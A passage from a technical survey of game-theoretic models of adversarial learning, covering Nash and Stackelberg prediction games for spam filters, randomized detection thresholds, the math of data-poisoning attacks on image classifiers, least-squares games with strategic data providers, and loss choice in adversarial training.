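Whether the players move without seeing each other's choices, know each other's cost functions and act rationally depends on the application. If the adversary can learn about the model before it moves, Brückner and colleagues recommend a Stackelberg game instead. The number of equilibria is a mathematical question, and most of the paper's theory addresses it.

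At least one equilibrium exists if the losses are smooth and convex, the regularisers are smooth and strongly convex (they curve upward by at least some fixed amount everywhere), and each player's set of moves is convex, closed and bounded. Under these conditions, the learner has exactly one best model for any version of the data, and that model changes gradually as the data change. The same is true of the adversary's best reply to each model. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some pair of moves are best responses to each other.

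Most of these conditions are mild, but features that record only whether a word is present leave gaps between the possible moves. Allowing fractional values fills these gaps. Brückner and colleagues expect the resulting filter to be more cautious than necessary, but less cautious than a minimax filter.

### Why one equilibrium is better than two

Nash logistic regression, one of two filters in the paper, uses the losses

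$$\ell_L(z,y)=\log(1+e^{-yz}),\qquad \ell_A(z,y)=\log(1+e^{z}),$$

where $z$ is the spam score. The learner's regulariser is $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$, and the adversary's is half the average squared distance between the original and altered messages.

When a game has more than one equilibrium, both players can do badly if they follow different ones. Suppose the training data consist of one legitimate message with a single feature equal to 0, and both penalties have strength 0.1. In one equilibrium, the learner sets $w=1.48$ and the sender moves the feature to −1.48. The score is about −2.2, the message gets through, and each player's cost is 0.22. In another equilibrium, $w=-1.48$ and the feature is 1.48, with the same score and costs. If the learner follows the first equilibrium and the sender follows the second, $w$ and the feature are both 1.48. The score is then +2.2, the filter blocks a message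 that both players wanted delivered, and each player's cost is 2.41.

Neither player acted irrationally. Each picked a move from an equilibrium, but the game gave them no basis for choosing the same one. As the penalties get weaker, the loss from this mismatch grows without limit. This illustrates the general warning by Brückner and colleagues that moves from two different equilibria can be arbitrarily bad for both players.

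Their main theorem rules this out under three further conditions. The two losses must have the same second derivative at every score. The product $\rho_L\rho_A$ must be large enough. And either the players give each message the same weight, or the adversary's cost of changing one message must not depend on how it changes the others. For Nash logistic regression with all weights equal to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of messages, it is enough that

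$$\rho_L\rho_A\ge 1.$$

If senders can alter their mail easily, $\rho_A$ is small and the learner has to regularise strongly, which makes sense because the training data are then a poor guide to future mail. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the one-message example, the extra equilibria disappear once the product reaches one quarter.

The requirement of equal second derivatives is restrictive, as Brückner and colleagues acknowledge. Their adversary can care about different messages than the learner does, but the shape of its loss has to match the learner's. So the theorem does not cover every adversary whose goals conflict only in part with the learner's.

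Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, had already published conditions for a unique equilibrium, but Kanzow later found a flaw in the proof. The proof concerns a matrix that describes how each player's marginal costs change as both players move. It split the matrix in two, showed that the eigenvalues of each part had positive real parts, and concluded that the sum had the same property. That does not follow. For example,

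$$\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\4&1\end{pmatrix}$$

both have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has an eigenvalue of −2. The three authors of the 2012 paper repaired the theorem by requiring the matrix to be positive definite, a stronger property that does survive addition. Equal second derivatives and strong enough penalties are what they need to prove it.

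The 2012 paper gives two ways to compute the equilibrium. One starts from any weights and the unaltered messages. In each round, it finds each player's best reply to the other's current move and shifts both players part of the way towards those replies. The size of the shift is chosen to reduce the total that the players could still save by deviating, which is zero at the equilibrium. The drawback is that each round requires solving several optimisation problems.

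The other method, extragradient descent, needs little besides gradients. Each player takes a trial step that improves its own objective. The algorithm then recomputes the gradients at the trial point and uses them to update the original point. The trial step helps because a player's gradient at the starting point does not reflect the opponent's move, and players who follow such gradients can end up circling an equilibrium. Under the conditions of the theorem, extragradient descent converges to the unique equilibrium. The resulting model is an ordinary regularised logistic regression, but it is fitted to the data that senders would produce in response to it.

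### Choosing a threshold at random

The equilibrium in Nash logistic regression is a single filter. In many other detection problems, no single filter can be part of an equilibrium, because an attacker who can predict the filter will stay just within what it allows, and the defender will then want to change it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) studies such a problem with a finite number of possible attacks.

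In their model, a user is an attacker with probability $p$ and otherwise behaves randomly, following a distribution both players know. The attacker chooses a pattern of behaviour that brings a reward $r$, and loses $c_d$ if the defender detects it. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, plus $c_{fa}$ for each false alarm. The players move simultaneously.

With $N$ possible patterns, there are $2^N$ ways to choose which to flag. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender needs at most $N+1$ of them, the rules that flag every pattern whose reward to the attacker is at or above some threshold. At equilibrium, the defender usually chooses the threshold at random.

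Suppose one user in five is an attacker, detection costs the attacker 4, a false alarm costs the defender 2, and there are three patterns with rewards of 1, 2 and 3. If normal users produce these patterns 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, the equilibrium looks like this:

| Reward of pattern | Share of normal use | Share of attacks | Chance of detection | Attacker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
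| 1 | 70% | 40% | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 25% | 1 |
| 3 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 1 |

The defender flags rewards of 2 and above a quarter of the time, flags only the reward of 3 another quarter of the time, and flags nothing the other half. Each extra unit of reward therefore raises the chance of detection by a quarter. The attacker loses 4 if detected, so the added expected loss exactly cancels the extra reward, and the attacker has no reason to prefer one pattern to another.

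The attacker in turn makes the defender indifferent between flagging and not flagging. By flagging the top pattern, the defender gains $0.2\times4\times0.2=0.16$ from detected attacks and loses $0.8\times2\times0.1=0.16$ to false alarms. For the middle pattern, both figures are 0.32. The attacker uses the middle pattern twice as often as the top one, the same ratio as in normal use. In general, the equilibrium attacker copies the distribution of normal behaviour wherever detection is uncertain, but only among the more rewarding patterns.

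The payoffs are not zero-sum, because the attacker gains nothing from false alarms. But the cost of false alarms depends only on the defender's rule, so adding it to the attacker's payoff would not change which attack the attacker prefers. Dritsoula and colleagues use this to show that the game has the same best responses as a zero-sum game. The defender's equilibrium strategy is therefore also a minimax strategy. The equivalence also means that any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other, as in every zero-sum game, so it does not matter if the players choose strategies from different equilibria.

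The equivalence depends on the strong assumptions that the attacker keeps its reward even if the defender detects it, and that the penalty for detection is the same for every attack. Dritsoula and colleagues say that the first assumption does not fit spam filtering, where a blocked message earns the spammer nothing. They think it fits malicious apps better, since an app has often done some of its harm by the time a store removes it.

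### When the adversary moves first

In some models, the adversary is the leader and the learner is the follower. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) describes one that Liu and Chawla built in 2009. The adversary first alters the whole training set, and the learner then fits a linear classifier to the result. Liu and Chawla used a genetic algorithm to search for the adversary's best move, and a year later they studied a simpler version in which the two payoffs always have the same sum.

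Having the adversary move first is hard to defend as a model of evasion, because a spammer does not show the provider next month's mail before the provider builds its filter. The spammer is also not committed to that mail, since it can rewrite the next batch as soon as the filter changes. The model therefore gives the learner information it will not have, so a filter designed this way can perform better in the model than in use.

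When providers retrain on last month's spam, they are responding to an old move that the spammer is free to abandon. Brückner and colleagues suggest treating a learner that retrains on the attacks it has seen as playing the simultaneous game repeatedly, which seems closer to what happens.

In poisoning, by contrast, the attacker does move first. It places altered images on the web, and a company later collects them and trains a model on them. The attacker cannot take the images back once training has begun, so it is fully committed to its move. The learner responds by fitting a model to whatever data it has, and does not need to know which images are poisoned.

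Lu and colleagues write this as

$$\max_{D_p}\;L(D_v,\,w_*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_*\in\arg\min_w L(D_{tr}\cup D_p,\,w).$$

The learner minimises its loss on the clean training data $D_{tr}$ together with the poisoned points $D_p$. The attacker wants the resulting model to do badly on clean validation data $D_v$. Although the attacker aims only to harm the model, the game is not zero-sum, because the two players measure loss on different data.

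The poisoned points affect the attacker's objective only through the learner's weights, so the attacker has to work out how those weights will respond. If the learner's model were simply the mean of its data, one poisoned value among $N$ clean ones would shift the mean by $1/(N+1)$ for each unit that the attacker moved it. For a smooth training loss $f$ and poisoned points $z$, the general formula is

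$$\frac{dw_*}{dz}=-\big(\nabla^2_{ww}f\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{wz}f,$$

provided the inverse exists. For a neural network this matrix would be enormous, and Lu and colleagues use a method that needs only its product with the gradient of the attacker's loss. They also train a separate network to generate the poisoned images, so that the attacker can produce thousands at once, all with their original labels.

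They tested the attack on the MNIST handwritten digits, with 3 poisoned images for every 100 clean training images. The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy each model lost.

| Model (accuracy without poison) | Attacker leads | Learner leads | Attacker leads, zero-sum losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (92.35%) | 2.79 | 2.56 | 0.02 |
| Three-layer network (98.04%) | 1.50 | 1.06 | −0.03 |
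| Convolutional network (99.13%) | 1.11 | 0.47 | −0.42 |

In the zero-sum version, the attacker tries to raise the learner's loss on the training set, including the poison. That loss is a poor guide to errors on clean test images, and the accuracy of both networks rose. The attack also depends on anticipating how the learner will retrain. When Lu and colleagues generated the poison against a fixed model, the accuracy of logistic regression fell by only 0.05 points and that of the three-layer network by 0.02. The full attack did more damage on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, where it cut the accuracy of a standard deep network from 94.95% to 89.41%.

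Lu and colleagues conclude from the middle columns that a model is more robust when the learner moves first. The attack was weaker against all three models in that case, though only slightly for logistic regression. Their standard test trains a new model on the finished poison, so part of the difference may come from a worse-designed attack rather than a better defence.

Lu and colleagues regard both orders as realistic for poisoning, depending on whether the defender is aware of the threat. An aware learner can lead by committing to a training procedure instead of a finished model, for example by announcing that it will discard training points with unusual gradients. Sever, a defence of this kind, reduced the damage to logistic regression from 2.79 points to 2.13, but they suggest that an attacker who designed its poison with Sever in mind might get around it. That attacker would be a follower,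 even though it acts before training starts.

Papers still disagree about whether the learner or the adversary moves first. Brückner and colleagues wrote in 2012 that the leader is typically the learner, while Benfield and colleagues, in 2024, put the learner first for evasion and second for poisoning. Some of this disagreement is about what counts as the learner's move. Poisoning comes before the move if the move is a set of fitted weights, but after it if the move is a training procedure that the attacker can study in advance.

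## The learner commits and the adversary pursues its own ends

A spammer can open a mailbox with the provider whose filter it wants to get past, send test messages there and see which ones reach the inbox. After enough tests it will know a good deal about the filter, so the players no longer choose without knowing anything about each other's move. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) therefore make the learner the leader. In their Stackelberg prediction game, the learner commits to a model, and the adversary sees it and then changes the data to best serve its own goals.

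Their examples suggest that real attackers take existing defences into account. Spammers write message templates for their botnets (networks of hijacked computers) to score low on current filters. Credit card fraudsters choose how much to charge, and at which kinds of business, to avoid setting off the card company's alerts. These attackers want delivery or profit, which is why Brückner and Scheffer think the minimax model is often too pessimistic.

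A Nash filter avoids that pessimism, but it relies on the adversary playing its part of the same equilibrium without having seen the filter. In the Stackelberg game, the adversary can see the model, so it only has to solve an ordinary optimisation problem, without guessing what the learner will do. It also does not matter whether the simultaneous game has several equilibria or none.

The game assumes that the adversary knows the model exactly and finds its best response. Brückner and Scheffer describe spammers as following rules of thumb drawn from past experience and experiments with the filter, which is much less than the game assumes. In a zero-sum game, a learner can safely overestimate what the adversary knows, but here the same mistake can leave it worse off. In the filter game, the provider gets 3 by committing to the tolerant filter, but only if the spammer finds out. A spammer who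 still expected the aggressive filter would keep disguising its mail, and the provider would get 1.

### Turning two problems into one

The players' costs $C_L$ and $C_A$ are those of the simultaneous game, with the same squared penalties as in Nash logistic regression. The adversary's cost is therefore

$$C_A(w,\dot x)=\sum_i c_{A,i}\,\ell_A(w\cdot\dot x_i,\,y_i)+\frac{\rho_A}{2n}\sum_i\|\dot x_i-x_i\|^2.$$

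where $\dot x_i$ is again the altered version of message $x_i$.

Because the learner now moves first, it has to solve a bilevel problem:

$$\min_w\;\max_{\dot x\in R(w)} C_L(w,\dot x),\qquad R(w)=\arg\min_{\dot x'} C_A(w,\dot x').$$

$R(w)$ is the set of the adversary's best responses to $w$, and the maximum applies the pessimistic rule for ties.

Bilevel problems are NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear, so no known method solves all of them in reasonable time. Much of the difficulty comes from limits on what the adversary can do. As $w$ changes, the adversary's best response may reach one of these limits, and the learner's objective then has a kink where methods based on derivatives fail.

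Brückner and Scheffer remove the limits. Their adversary may move a message anywhere in the space of features, as long as it pays for the distance. They also require $\ell_A$ to be smooth and convex in the score. $C_A$ then has exactly one minimum for each $w$, at the point where its gradient is zero:

$$c_{A,i}\,\ell_A'(w\cdot\dot x_i,\,y_i)\,w+\frac{\rho_A}{n}(\dot x_i-x_i)=0.$$

Rearranging gives the adversary's response:

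$$\dot x_i=x_i+\tau_i w,\qquad \tau_i=-\frac{n\,c_{A,i}}{\rho_A}\,\ell_A'(w\cdot\dot x_i,\,y_i).$$

The adversary shifts every message along $w$, because moving it in any other direction would cost something without changing the score. When the adversary wants a lower score, $\tau_i$ is negative. The score after the shift is $w\cdot x_i+\tau_i\|w\|^2$, so the learner can drop $\dot x$ from the problem altogether and solve

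$$\min_{w,\tau}\;\sum_i c_{L,i}\,\ell_L\big(w\cdot x_i+\tau_i\|w\|^2,\,y_i\big)+\frac{\rho_L}{2}\|w\|^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \tau_i=-\frac{n\,c_{A,i}}{\rho_A}\,\ell_A'\big(w\cdot x_i+\tau_i\|w\|^2,\,y_i\big)\ \text{ for every } i.$$

This is a single-level problem with one equation per message. The learner can represent everything the adversary does to a message by the single number $\tau_i$, even in one of Brückner and Scheffer's email collections, which has 541,713 features. The adversary's best response is unique, so the tie-breaking rule no longer matters.

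The $\|w\|^2$ in the new score is what separates a leader from a player in the simultaneous game. Take a spam message with one feature equal to 2, and suppose that $\tau=-1$. The spammer lowers the feature to $2-w$, and the score becomes

$$w(2-w)=2w-w^2.$$

At $w=1$ the score is 1 and the filter catches the message. At $w=2$ the score is 0, and for larger weights the message gets through. A leader can anticipate that raising the weight will eventually lower the score, because the spammer has more to gain from changing the feature. A learner in the simultaneous game treats the altered message as fixed when it chooses $w$, so in its calculation a larger weight raises the score.

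The reformulation has two weaknesses. The single-level problem is generally not convex, so standard solvers may stop at a filter that is better than similar filters but not the best overall. Free movement also allows fractions of words, as in the simultaneous game.

### Three adversaries and the filters they call for

The learner still has to choose $\ell_A$, which represents what the adversary wants. Brückner and Scheffer work through three choices: worst-case, linear and logistic loss. The table shows what each adversary would do to an obvious spam message that scores 2 and a plainly legitimate one that scores −2. Here $w$ has length 1, $\rho_A=1$ and every message matters equally to the adversary. For the worst-case adversary, a one-unit limit on movement replaces the movement penalty.

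| Adversary's loss | Spam, originally 2 | Legitimate mail, originally −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 1 | −1 |
| Linear | 1 | −3 |
| Logistic | 1.23 | −2.11 |

A **worst-case** adversary has $\ell_A=-\ell_L$, so it tries to get spam delivered and legitimate mail blocked. If the learner's loss is convex, its negative is not (unless both are linear), and the derivation above no longer applies. Brückner and Scheffer go back to the bilevel problem, which splits into a separate maximisation for each message, and they rewrite the movement penalty as a limit on distance. If that limit is $r$, the most harmful move reduces the margin by $r\|w\|$. A learner that uses the hinge loss therefore minimises

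$$\sum_i c_{L,i}\max\big(0,\;1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i+r\|w\|\big)+\frac{\rho_L}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

This is the Euclidean counterpart of the minimax formula for small shifts to every feature. It is also a case of the "SVM for invariances", an earlier classifier designed to withstand a given set of changes to its inputs. The filter guards equally against changes to spam and to legitimate mail, even though no sender wants legitimate mail blocked.

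With a **linear** loss, $\ell_A(z)=z$, every sender wants as low a spam score as possible. The slope of this loss is always 1, so $\tau_i=-n\,c_{A,i}/\rho_A$, and each score falls by

$$\kappa_i=\frac{n\,c_{A,i}}{\rho_A}\|w\|^2.$$

If $\kappa_i=\kappa$ for every message and the learner uses the hinge loss, the loss is zero on a spam message that scores at least $1+\kappa$ before the shift and on a legitimate one that scores at most $-(1-\kappa)$. With $\kappa=0.5$, these thresholds are 1.5 and −0.5. This is the existing SVM with uneven margins, and its margin is wider on the spam side, where the learner expects attacks. As $\rho_A$ grows, the penalty for changing a message becomes prohibitive, $\kappa$ goes to zero, and the classifier becomes the ordinary SVM.

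Because the loss is linear, a sender of legitimate mail gains as much by lowering a score from −2 to −3 as from 1 to 0, so the model oddly predicts that people will rewrite messages that were never at risk. With $\kappa=1.5$, the learner accepts a score of +0.5 for a legitimate message because it predicts that the sender will lower the score to −1. If the sender changes nothing, the filter blocks the message. A provider can reduce this risk by setting $c_{A,i}$ close to zero for legitimate mail, which also brings $\kappa_i$ close to zero.

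The **logistic** loss, $\ell_A(z)=\log(1+e^z)$, largely avoids the problem. Its slope is close to 1 for a message that the filter will clearly block and close to 0 for one that will clearly pass, so senders make an effort only where they have something to gain. The equation for $\tau_i$ has no simple solution, but it is smooth and easy to solve numerically.

Brückner and Scheffer counted the words that senders would add or delete in this version of the game. At $\rho_A=4$, the average was 32.2 words in a spam message and 3.0 in a legitimate one. At $\rho_A=64$, it was 15.8 words in spam and almost none in legitimate mail. These are the model's predictions, not observations of real senders, but the pattern is plausible because, as Brückner and Scheffer point out, few people write ordinary email with filters in mind, though senders of newsletters may have to. The optimal filter keeps a wide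 margin for spam and treats most legitimate mail as it stands. In their spam tests, this version of the game won more often than it lost against every other method.

### Squared error, and people who want a particular prediction

With the logistic loss, the learner has no guarantee of finding the best filter. *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* (Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding, 2020) studies a version that does have this guarantee, in which both players use squared error. It focuses on people who supply data about themselves and want a specific prediction in return, so their aims lie between honesty and malice. *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of policyholders who adjust what they tell a health insurer to get a lower premium.

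Each training example now has a true value $y_i$, which the learner wants to predict, and a target $z_i$, which the data provider would like the learner to predict. Once the provider knows $w$, it chooses the data to report by solving

$$\min_{\dot x_i}\;(w\cdot\dot x_i-z_i)^2+\gamma\|\dot x_i-x_i\|^2,$$

where γ is the cost of moving away from the truth. The best response is again a shift along $w$, and this time $\tau_i$ has an explicit formula:

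$$\tau_i=\frac{z_i-w\cdot x_i}{\gamma+\|w\|^2}.$$

The learner's prediction after the manipulation is therefore

$$w\cdot\dot x_i=\frac{w\cdot x_i+\alpha z_i}{1+\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\|w\|^2}{\gamma}.$$

The resulting prediction is a weighted average of what the learner would have predicted from honest data and what the provider wants it to predict. The provider's target has more influence when the model's weights are larger and less when the cost of manipulation is higher.

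The adversary's manipulation doesn't always hurt the learner. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, test their methods on 1,599 red wines, for which the learner predicts a quality score between 0 and 10 from 11 measurements. They suppose that a "modest" producer wants every wine to score at least 6, and is happy with the true score if it is higher. If a wine deserves a 7, the producer's target is the true score, and the manipulation divides the learner's error by $1+\alpha$, but if a wine deserves a 4, the manipulation pulls the prediction up towards 6. The learner has to balance the help with good wines against the harm with poor ones when it chooses how large to make $w$.

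### One customer and one weight

The smallest possible case shows what commitment is worth. Suppose an insurer predicts a customer's costs by multiplying a self-reported risk factor by a weight $w$. The true factor is $x=1$ and the true cost is $y=1$. The customer would like the insurer to predict $z=0$, and the cost of misreporting is $\gamma=2.25$. The customer then reports $1/(1+w^2/\gamma)$, and the insurer's prediction is

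$$\frac{w}{1+w^2/\gamma}.$$

A larger weight raises the prediction up to $w=\sqrt\gamma=1.5$. Beyond that, it gives the customer so much reason to understate the risk that the prediction falls. At $w=1.5$ the customer reports 0.5 and the insurer predicts 0.75. The squared error is $0.25^2=0.0625$, and no other weight gives a smaller error.

If the insurer ignored the incentive to misreport, it would use $w=1$, which is exactly right for honest data. A minimax insurer would choose the same weight if it assumed only that the report could be off by up to 0.5 in either direction. With $w=1$, the customer reports 0.69 and the squared error is 0.095, about 50% higher than under the best commitment.

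Now suppose the insurer doesn't commit but instead refits its model each time the customer changes the report. After a report of 0.69, the weight that gives the right prediction is $1/0.69=1.44$. The customer sees the new weight and reports less, so the insurer refits again.

| Fit | Weight | Customer's report | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.063 |
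| 3 | 1.93 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.128 |
| 5 | 4.12 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.268 |

Each refit would have given zero error on the previous report. The second happens to be close to the best commitment, but the insurer has no reason to stop there, since a weight of 1.93 would fit the latest report better. The results get worse from then on.

The process never settles, because the game has no Nash equilibrium. Each new weight is $1+w^2/\gamma$, where $w$ is the old one. An equilibrium would need a weight that refitting leaves unchanged, so that

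$$w=1+\frac{w^2}{\gamma},\quad\text{or}\quad w^2-\gamma w+\gamma=0.$$

This equation has no real solution when γ is below 4. When γ is 4 or more, misreporting is expensive enough for the insurer to find a weight that makes the prediction exactly right, and neither side then wants to change anything.

Capping the weight restores an equilibrium, but a poor one. If the insurer can't go above $w=3$, it ends up at 3, the customer reports 0.2, and the insurer predicts 0.6. The squared error is 0.16, higher than at the start. The existence theorem for the simultaneous game also required each player's set of moves to be bounded, and here the choice of bound determines the equilibrium.

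As with the tolerant filter, the insurer gains from $w=1.5$ only if it is bound to that choice, because after seeing a report of 0.5 it would want to switch to $w=2$. The commitment also hurts honest customers. An honest customer would report 1 and get a prediction of 1.5, because the insurer chose the weight assuming that people understate their risk.

### From dozens of matrix problems to a point on a sphere

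The insurer can find the peak by hand when there is only one weight, but with thousands of features the loss is a nonconvex ratio of two polynomials in $w$. Li and Liu (2024), in *Error Analysis of Spherically Constrained Least Squares Reformulation*, note that these games are often NP-hard but single out the least-squares game as a notable exception. Researchers have found several ways to solve it, each much faster than the one before.

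Bishop and colleagues used bisection. They guess a value $q$ for the smallest achievable loss and test whether any $w$ can do better. If the loss is a fraction $N/D$ with $D$ positive, it is below $q$ exactly when $N-qD$ is negative, so they minimise $N-qD$. This is still not a convex problem, but by the S-lemma, a theorem about pairs of quadratic functions, a semidefinite program gives the same answer. (A semidefinite program is a convex problem in which a matrix that depends on the unknowns must have no negative eigenvalues.) They then raise or lower $q$ depending on the result and repeat the test. In experiments by Wang and colleagues in 2021, this took about 30 semidefinite programs per game.

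The 2021 paper shows that a single semidefinite program is enough. Wang and colleagues treat the guess as another unknown, μ, and find the largest μ for which no $w$ has a loss below μ. They then rotate the coordinates to split the one large matrix condition into many small ones, which turns the task into a second-order cone program, a convex problem that is much easier to solve. With 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, bisection took 7,496 seconds, the single semidefinite program 178, and the cone program 0.37. The last figure excludes the 0.41 seconds needed to compute the rotation. With that time included, the speedup over bisection is closer to 10,000-fold than to the 20,000-fold the paper reports.

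The rotation becomes the bottleneck as the number of features grows. In 2022, Wang and colleagues avoided it with a change of variables:

$$\tilde w=\frac{2}{\sqrt\gamma\,(1+\alpha)}\,w,\qquad \tilde\alpha=\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha+1}.$$

Since $\alpha=\|w\|^2/\gamma$, some algebra shows that $\|\tilde w\|^2+\tilde\alpha^2=1$. Every model therefore corresponds to a point on a sphere of radius 1. Geometrically this is a stereographic projection, which mapmakers use to relate a globe to a flat map. Zero weights sit at one pole, and the weights grow without limit towards the other. In the new variables, the prediction after manipulation is

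$$\frac{\sqrt\gamma}{2}\,\tilde w\cdot x_i+\frac{1+\tilde\alpha}{2}\,z_i.$$

The prediction no longer contains a fraction and is linear in the unknowns. The learner now has an ordinary least-squares problem, except that the solution must lie on the sphere.

For the insurer, the sphere is a circle and the prediction is $0.75\,\tilde w$. The insurer brings the prediction as close as possible to 1 by taking the largest $\tilde w$ on the circle, which is 1. Then $\tilde\alpha=0$, so $\alpha=1$ and $w=1.5$, as before.

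A sphere is not a convex set, but there is a simple test for whether a point on it is the best one. Collect the unknowns in a vector $r=(\tilde w,\tilde\alpha)$ and write the loss as $r^\top Hr+2g^\top r+p$, where $H$, $g$ and $p$ depend only on the data. A point $r$ on the sphere is optimal if some number λ satisfies

$$(H+\lambda I)\,r=-g,\qquad H+\lambda I\ \text{has no negative eigenvalues.}$$

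To see why, we can add $\lambda(\|r\|^2-1)$ to the loss. This term is zero on the sphere, so it doesn't change the loss there. The sum is convex, and the equation makes its gradient zero at $r$, so no other point on the sphere can have a lower loss.

The method requires that a best model exist. If every provider's target were the true value, the learner would want the providers to have as much influence as possible, and larger weights could keep improving the predictions indefinitely. The optimum would then be the pole, which corresponds to no finite model.

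For a fixed accuracy, the time needed to solve the problem on the sphere grows roughly in proportion to the number of nonzero entries in the data. This helps greatly with text, where most words are missing from most messages. Li and Liu later analysed the error of the model this method produces and judged it reliable. Their analysis concerns the solution of the game, so a learner still needs other reasons to believe that its data providers play it.

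Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, keep the sphere and solve the problem with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). The method works with two copies of the unknown vector. One copy, $r$, fits the data and may leave the sphere, while the other, $s$, has to stay on it. A third vector, $v$, keeps a running total of their disagreement. Each round has three steps:

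1. Find the $r$ that best trades off a low loss against closeness to $s+v$, by solving a system of linear equations.
2. Set $s$ to $r-v$, rescaled to length 1.
3. Add $s-r$ to $v$.

The matrix in step 1 is the same in every round, so the algorithm can factorise it once and reuse the result. The table compares running times for 15,000 examples with 30,000 features, where one entry in 10,000 is nonzero.

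| Method | Wang and colleagues, 2022 | Wei and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cone program | 991 s | 342 s |
| Earlier solver on the sphere | 0.037 s | 1.35 s |
| ADMM on the sphere | – | 0.68 s |

In the 2026 column alone, ADMM is about twice as fast as the earlier solver. But the earlier solver took 36 times as long in the 2026 tests as in the 2022 ones, while the cone program ran almost three times faster. A change of computer is unlikely to explain both, so software or settings may have affected the comparison. The earlier solver was also faster in some of Wei and colleagues' own tests. It took 2.8 seconds against ADMM's 9.0 with 90,000 examples, and 6.5 seconds against 62.8 with 15,000 examples and a hundred times as many nonzero entries.

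Wei and colleagues also try to prove that ADMM always reaches the best model, but the argument seems to have a gap. They show that the method approaches a point where the first-order conditions hold, and then treat any such point as optimal. For the insurer, $w=-1.5$ satisfies these conditions too, and its squared error of 3.06 is the largest of any weight. The eigenvalue condition rules out this weight, so a user could check that condition after a run. In the tests on real data, ADMM's losses matched the cone program's to within one part in 10,000.

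These fast algorithms work only when the predictor is linear, both sides use squared error, and the learner knows γ and every provider's target. In the experiments on wine and insurance data, the researchers made up the targets. The NeurIPS (2020) meta-review of Bishop and colleagues' paper raised the concern that the setting was "fairly narrow", and Wei and colleagues still list other losses and nonlinear predictors as future work. For those, learners mostly have to use gradient methods, which may not find the best commitment.

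### The same commitment against an antagonist

The solvers find the learner's best commitment against the adversary it has described to them. Suppose the insurer is wrong about what the other side wants, and faces someone who wants the prediction to be as far off as possible. Suppose also that this antagonist can change the report by up to 0.5 in either direction, the same distance the self-interested customer moved it when $w$ was 1.5.

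| Weight | Squared error, customer wants a prediction of 0 | Squared error, antagonist within ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.0625 | 1.56 |

Against $w=1.5$, the antagonist raises the report to 1.5. The insurer then predicts 2.25, and its squared error is 25 times what it expected. The insurer chose a high weight to offset a report it expected to be too low, so a report that is too high does the most damage. With $w=1$, the antagonist can push the prediction to 0.5 or 1.5, and the squared error is 0.25 either way. Moving the weight in either direction would make one of these errors worse, so $w=1$ is the minimax choice. Compared with $w=1$, choosing $w=1.5$ lowers the insurer's squared error by 0.03 if it has understood the customer and raises it by 1.31 if it is really facing the antagonist.

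## Giving attacker and defender different losses

The insurer and its customer had different losses because they wanted different things, but a learner may also have reason to use two losses when its adversary wants exactly what harms it. In classification, these players compete over the number of errors. Gradient methods cannot optimize that number because it stays the same under most small changes and then jumps. Adversarial training therefore replaces it with cross-entropy for both players. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this replacement works for the learner but misleads the adversary.

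### When a higher loss is not an error

Cross-entropy is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If the network makes a mistake, some wrong class has at least as high a probability, so $p$ is at most one half and the loss is at least $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. The loss divided by $\ln 2$ is therefore an upper bound on the error, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The learner can limit its error by lowering this bound, but an attacker may raise the bound without causing any mistakes.

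Suppose a network chooses among 1,000 classes, and the attacker can produce either of two altered images. The numbers follow an example by Robey and colleagues, with an offset of 0.0005.

| Altered image | Probability of correct class | Highest wrong class | Cross-entropy | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0015 | 0.0010 | 6.5 | No |
| B | 0.4995 | 0.5005 | 0.69 | Yes |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks image A. The network gives A's correct class a low probability, but it gives every wrong class a lower one, so it still classifies A correctly.

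The number of classes limits how misleading the loss can be. With $K$ classes, a network that classifies an image correctly gives the right class a probability of at least $1/K$, so its loss is at most $\ln K$. A loss above $\ln K$ therefore means the classification is wrong, while a loss below $\ln 2$ means it is right. Between these values it could be either. This range runs from 0.69 to 6.9 for 1,000 classes, and from 0.69 to 2.3 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. With two classes there is no such range, and raising the cross-entropy always raises the probability of the wrong class, so the objection does not apply to a spam filter.

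Another example from Robey and colleagues shows that the attacker can go wrong with only three classes. A linear classifier gives the point $(x_1,x_2)$ the scores $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$, and the first class is correct. The point starts at (0, −1), with scores of 1, 0 and 0, and the attacker can move it a distance of up to 0.8.

| Attack | New point | Scores | Cross-entropy | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
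| Maximise cross-entropy | (0, −0.2) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | No |
| Help the third class | (0.57, −0.43) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | Yes |

The first attack raises the loss more because it brings both wrong classes closer to the right one. But the attacker only needs one of them to score higher than the right class to cause an error.

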